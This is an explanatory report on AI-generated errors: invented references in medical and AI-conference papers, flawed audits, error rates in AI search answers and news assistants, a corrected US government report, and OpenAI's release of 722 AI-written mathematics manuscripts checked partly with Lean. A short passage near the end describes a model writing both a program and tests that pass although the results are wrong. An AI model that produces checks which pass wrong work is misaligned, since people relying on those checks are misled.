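An audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet*, found the same trend with a different method. The share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate was 57% higher in review articles, which researchers use as summaries of the evidence, than in other papers.

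The two audits produced very different figures. Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references in just over three years of papers, as ThePrint (2026) reports, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The references that Topaz's team left out probably account for much of the gap. The team checked only references with a PubMed identification number, which excluded 23% of the total, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). A paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so one would expect most of the invented references to be among those excluded.

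Audits of conferences also give different figures. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan by the company GPTZero of 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The scan found 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of the total. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found at least two likely inventions in roughly one paper in 20 at the same conference. They also counted real titles with badly wrong author lists. People at GPTZero confirmed each of the company's 100 cases by hand, whereas *Phantom References* describes its cases only as likely.

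### When the audit is wrong

False alarms are a serious problem for these audits, because nearly all references are real. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter then repeated the audit with the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. None of the 939 references flagged the first time turned out to be invented. The extraction software had garbled some identifiers and found no references in 16 papers.

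The second audit found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of them combined the subject of a real paper with invented authors and an altered title or venue. An automated comparison of author names caught only two of these. By this count, the first audit had raised hundreds of false alarms and missed the invented references, most of which were in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

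Smaller audits have similar problems. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education, but manual checks confirmed only 30 as invented. At one 2026 conference, 2.3% of papers contained at least one invented reference. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) also had people confirm each suspected case, and found nearly 300 affected papers among 17,842 from language technology conferences. Without this step, an automated count may reflect the software's errors more than errors in the papers.

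### Checks that cost four cents

Zhao and colleagues' data also give a rough detection probability, d, for ordinary review. arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists, but the submissions they rejected contained about 21% of the invented references. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references were still there, so d for the whole journal process was about 0.15. Doctors who edited faulty AI drafts of patient messages had a higher detection rate, catching a third of them.

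The references went unchecked even though checking them would have cost little. Russinovich and colleagues' automated audit cost about $0.04 per paper for one conference. At that price, checking all 2.5 million papers in the *Lancet* audit would cost about $100,000. Each NeurIPS paper in GPTZero's scan had three to five expert reviewers, but reviewers focus on methods and results, and many probably assume that the references exist.

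Publishers have been slow to act on papers that an audit flagged for invented references. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of them remained uncorrected. Most contained only one or two such references, and researchers disagree about whether journals should retract or correct these papers.

### References that later papers copy

An incorrect reference can spread when researchers copy it from another paper's list without opening the source. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same invalid citation in 16 papers at three major AI conferences. In another case it traced, a prominent paper gave the wrong details for a source and later papers repeated them. Of the researchers it surveyed, 41.5% said they paste ready-made reference entries without checking them.

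Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Each citation makes the next one harder to detect, because a search for the reference now returns a result. Their method accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so it would miss an invented reference that many papers had cited.

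People were copying false references long before language models existed. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) describes a nonexistent article, "The art of writing a scientific article", that had almost 400 citations. Nair cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copied 70% to 90% of citations from other papers' reference lists, with one misprint appearing 78 times. A specialist in research ethics told Nature that misspelt names and wrong dates were also common. AI has added invented sources to a literature in which authors already copied errors freely. There is still little evidence that authors copy the sources AI invents, and some of the citations in *GhostCite* may have been ordinary human mistakes.

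### Search answers and news assistants

AI search answers have far more readers than court filings or papers. Google shows AI Overviews, which are short generated answers, above many of its search results. The company Oumi tested them on 4,326 searches for the New York Times and found that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports that more than half of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that answers became harder to verify as they became more accurate.

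Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. Estimates of how many wrong answers people see depend heavily on the assumed share of searches with an AI answer and the assumed error rate. TechSpot reports 57 million wrong answers an hour, which requires every search to show an AI answer and 10% of those answers to be wrong. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, reports 225 billion a year, which, at an error rate of 9%, implies that half of all searches show an AI answer.

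| Searches with an AI answer | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers per year | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| Half | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| Half | 1% | 25 billion | 2.9 million |
| A fifth | 1% | 10 billion | 1.1 million |

The lower rows may be more accurate, because Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions written to test language models, and most people search for easier things. Google told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the test has faulty reference answers, doesn't reflect real searches and relied on one AI model to grade another. These are reasonable objections to using 9% as the everyday error rate. But even the lowest row gives more than a million wrong answers an hour, and a reader who looks up a drug dose can't tell if the answer is wrong.

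The share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9% between the two rounds. The number of wrong answers would still have risen if Google had shown more than about 1.7 times as many AI answers in the second round. Oumi used the same test both times, so the fall wasn't caused by a change in how errors were detected. However, nobody measured how often the same searches led people to wrong answers before AI Overviews existed, so the audit can't show whether people are now better or worse informed.

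News assistants did considerably worse in an earlier audit. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* states that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources and 20% contained major factual errors. The headline is misleading, because an answer with a missing source can still be true. The 20% figure is the better measure of accuracy, and it describes assistants from 2025. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers, though their journalists are well placed to judge whether an answer misreports a story.

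### A corrected government report

Errors in an official document can spread into policy before anyone corrects them. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five official or quasi-official documents that contained AI-generated text or citations. One of the best-known cases, which Zhao and colleagues also mention, is a US government report on children's health from May 2025. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of its more than 500 references cited studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and published a corrected version. It never confirmed that AI had produced the references, although The Washington Post found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the links.

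About 99% of the report's references were real, so a spot check of 20 would have had roughly a three in four chance of finding no invented ones. A presidential order had already made the report the basis for a national strategy on children's health, due less than three months later. The corrected version removed the invented studies but kept the conclusions, and officials said the substance had not changed. That may be true of some claims, but any claim supported only by an invented study needs new evidence.

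### Errors that are easy to prove

Most of these records concern made-up cases or papers, because that is the easiest kind of error to prove. Anyone can search for a case and show the judge that it doesn't exist. To show that a brief misstates a real case, someone has to read the decision and argue about what it means, and the lawyer can reply that they only interpreted the decision generously.

Legal Reader reports that the company LawDistrict counted 3,609 errors in US court cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. These shares cover only the errors that courts caught. If courts catch 90% of invented citations but only 10% of misrepresented cases, 53 invented citations caught would mean about 59 in the filings, and 26 misrepresented cases caught would mean about 260. Misrepresented cases would then be more than four times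 as common in the filings as invented citations, even though courts caught about half as many.

The same bias affects the audits of papers. Zhao and colleagues say that real references cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented ones, and harder to detect. An audit that only looks up titles counts the misused real references as correct.

As models get better at looking up sources, they should invent fewer cases and papers, but they can still misread the ones they find. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), an appeals court noted in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. If that shift continues, Charlotin's count could keep falling while the number of misleading briefs stays the same. The fall is good evidence that fewer briefs cite nonexistent cases, but very weak evidence about how many misdescribe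 real ones.

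## How errors surfaced in 722 mathematics manuscripts written by AI

The errors in court filings and reference lists often came to light months after publication, if at all. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematical proofs at once and corrected some within a day. Mathematics also has a check that courts and journals lack, because a program can confirm every step of a proof once someone has written it as computer code.

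### Three withdrawals in a day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

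A day after releasing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, meaning a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and updating one citation.

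Reports disagree about who found the errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

OpenAI made its corrections easy to trace. Each withdrawn manuscript carries a note explaining the gap, and earlier versions of corrected manuscripts stay public. Medical journals, by contrast, left nearly all the papers with invented references uncorrected. In November, Mehta still gave the total as 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, so OpenAI had apparently not withdrawn any more by then.

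### Errors found and errors present

OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within a day. This figure may overstate the number of separate serious mistakes, because one mistake caused all three withdrawals and some revisions were minor. But the share of manuscripts that contain errors is probably higher than 2.4%, since nobody can read 722 research papers in a day.

Closer checking of other OpenAI papers found many more errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a tool called OSVerify, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision, so far more papers can have an error in the proof than a false theorem.

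Several AI reviewers can miss the same error. A draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, open for over 55 years, passed twelve rounds of checks by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the draft. OSVerify was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, so its method probably mattered more than the model.

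A random audit would have given a much better estimate than the count of corrections. Suppose specialists had read 60 randomly chosen manuscripts of the 722 in full and found serious errors in six. The estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 20%, or about 30 to 150 manuscripts. If they had found none, the upper limit would be about 5%, by the rule of three. At a week per manuscript, the audit would have taken more than a year of specialists' time, which is modest for a release of this size.

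In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the model must be fairly good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more by now. This argument is reasonable for the famous problems, which attract many readers, but weaker for a long manuscript on a narrow question that only a few people can follow.

The roughly 3,600 problems missing from the release also affect how many of the 372 families are likely to be wrong. If the model correctly solved 336 problems and produced a convincing but false proof for 1% of the rest, about 36 of the 372 families would be wrong, or nearly one in ten. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. To estimate the number of false results, readers would also need to know how often the model produced a proof that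 later failed a check.

### How a proof checker works

Most computer-checked proofs in this field use Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematics as code. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving software correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, which contains the basic rules of logic. Every step in a proof must follow from the definitions, the axioms or earlier results by one of these rules. The kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

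Suppose a manuscript replaces −(a − b) with −a − b. A tired referee might miss the error. In Lean, the author has to justify the replacement with a rule, but the rule for removing the brackets gives −a + b, so the proof fails at that line.

The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, regardless of its author or length. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof of 13 million lines that dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days. No person could read all of it carefully, but a computer can check every line equally strictly. The probability of detecting a logical gap is therefore close to 1 and doesn't fall as gaps become rarer.

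Writing the Lean code takes the most work. A Lean proof must include every step, even the obvious ones that a proof for human readers skips, and it can cite only results that someone has already formalised, not the centuries of published work that other proofs rely on. A researcher working on automatic formalisation told Scientific American that Lean still lacks the basic definitions and theorems in many areas of mathematics.

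Readers also have to make sure the kernel has checked the right thing. Authors can mark a gap in a Lean proof with the word "sorry", or add an assumption of their own. The Lean community's checklist for claimed proofs, *Did you prove it?*, covers whether the whole project compiles, whether the compiled files include the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Lean itself can have bugs, such as one that Trail of Bits (2026) reported and Lean's developers fixed within days.

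### What the checker leaves to people

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement and its definitions match what the paper claims. For example, a theorem might be about all numbers of a special kind, but a mistake in the formal definition might mean that no number qualifies. The formal theorem is then true only because it applies to no numbers, and the kernel accepts the proof even though it establishes nothing about the numbers in the paper.

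Such slips are common even when experts write the statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised and reviewed 50 theorem statements by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11, which the researchers fixed before release. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, has needed 511 such fixes. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people have time to read it several times.

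A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a short written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so the Lean proof passed even though the written proof was wrong.

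Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it weaker. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

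The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof is harmless to someone who only needs the theorem. But mathematicians often use an intermediate result from one paper in another, and the Lean proof doesn't verify an estimate that appears only in the written version.

### How many results came with Lean proofs

The published counts differ because they cover different things at different dates. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gave an early figure for solved problems. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 families, chosen for how famous their problems were.

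| Source | Date | Unit | With a Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindustan Times | Early October | Solved problems | 127 of 372 (34%) |
| Xie | October 11 | Prominent families | 19 of 38 (50%) |
| Infobae | Late November | Principal results | About 42% |

If the first and last rows count the same thing, the number rose from 127 to about 156 in under two months, which is plausible because OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs. Xie's 50% is probably higher because the problems chosen were famous. That figure also relies on labels that Xie recorded during a first, AI-assisted reading, without running any of the Lean code. In five more of Xie's families, the formal proof covered only a companion result, so the Lean code left the main claim unchecked.

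On any of these counts, at least half of the results had no formal proof of the main claim. Mowshowitz points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had one. If 36 results were false, as in the earlier example, all of them would be among the roughly 216 families without Lean proofs, so about one in six of those would be wrong.

### Who reads 722 manuscripts

A result that took the model three hours of computing can take a specialist weeks to check. Some manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long, and Xie notes that the release's catalogue of formal proofs marks their review status as "unchecked". Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects it will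 take time for the results to be accepted. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

Poor writing adds to the work of checking. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the manuscripts he looked at were better at citing other mathematicians.

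The main argument for releasing everything at once is that other researchers can use the results immediately. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics. Xie used a lemma from one manuscript on the limits of simple circuits to derive a more general result within the month. Even a failed proof may contain a sound lemma that someone else can use. But fast reuse also spreads errors when a lemma is wrong, as happened within the release when two manuscripts relied on a broken construction.

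Critics object to leaving the checking to others. In *Slopocalypse*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit called the release disorganised and noted that some of its proofs are wrong. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

As a compromise, Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested first announcing only the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have held back all three withdrawn manuscripts, along with many correct ones. OpenAI had done something similar in August 2026 with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, when it helped formalise the proofs of ten results and took responsibility for their correctness. But it described the October manuscripts as raw research data. Clearly separating the checked results from the rest would have let mathematicians use the checked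 ones with confidence and decide which of the others were worth their time.

### Errors in human proofs

Mathematicians make mistakes too, and formalisation is now exposing them. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Axiom reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, formalised the human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days. It says the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

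The Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, shows the same pattern. In seven of the 50 papers in that dataset, the AI audits found that the published theorem was false as stated because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. That is 14%, compared with the 2.4% of manuscripts that OpenAI changed, but the first figure comes from several audits of every statement and the second from one day's corrections.

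The omissions found in the Annals papers were mostly trivial, but this is weak evidence that the errors in OpenAI's manuscripts are minor too. The Annals papers had passed peer review before the AI audits, and the manuscripts had not. Newer papers can also contain worse errors. Researchers used *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a system that helps authors translate their papers into Lean, on their own work. In a paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

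### Cheap checks in other fields

Software tests are the nearest equivalent outside mathematics. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A computer can run thousands of tests after every change for almost nothing, and repetition doesn't make it less reliable.

Unlike a proof, which covers every possible input, a test covers only the inputs that someone chose. Suppose a program calculates operating margin, and its only test uses an income of 20 and revenue of 200. A faulty program that always returns 10% would pass. More tests would catch this fault, but they can't cover every case. A function that takes two ordinary 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

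Tests also depend on someone knowing the right answers. If the same model writes the program and the tests, it can misread the request in both. If a client wants margins without one-off charges, the model might write a program that includes the charges and tests that pass even though the margins are wrong.

Formal verification can remove the first of these limits. Engineers use it to check chip designs, and researchers in France used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta reports. The second limit remains, because someone still has to state exactly what the software should do. This is harder for a benefits system than for a theorem, since the law may be ambiguous or may not cover an unusual family.

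Other fields have simple checks that cover even less. A bookkeeping program can confirm that debits equal credits, but the books still balance if someone records a payment under the wrong heading. Looking up a court case confirms only that the case exists. Even in mathematics, there is no ready way to check most of what models write, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models.
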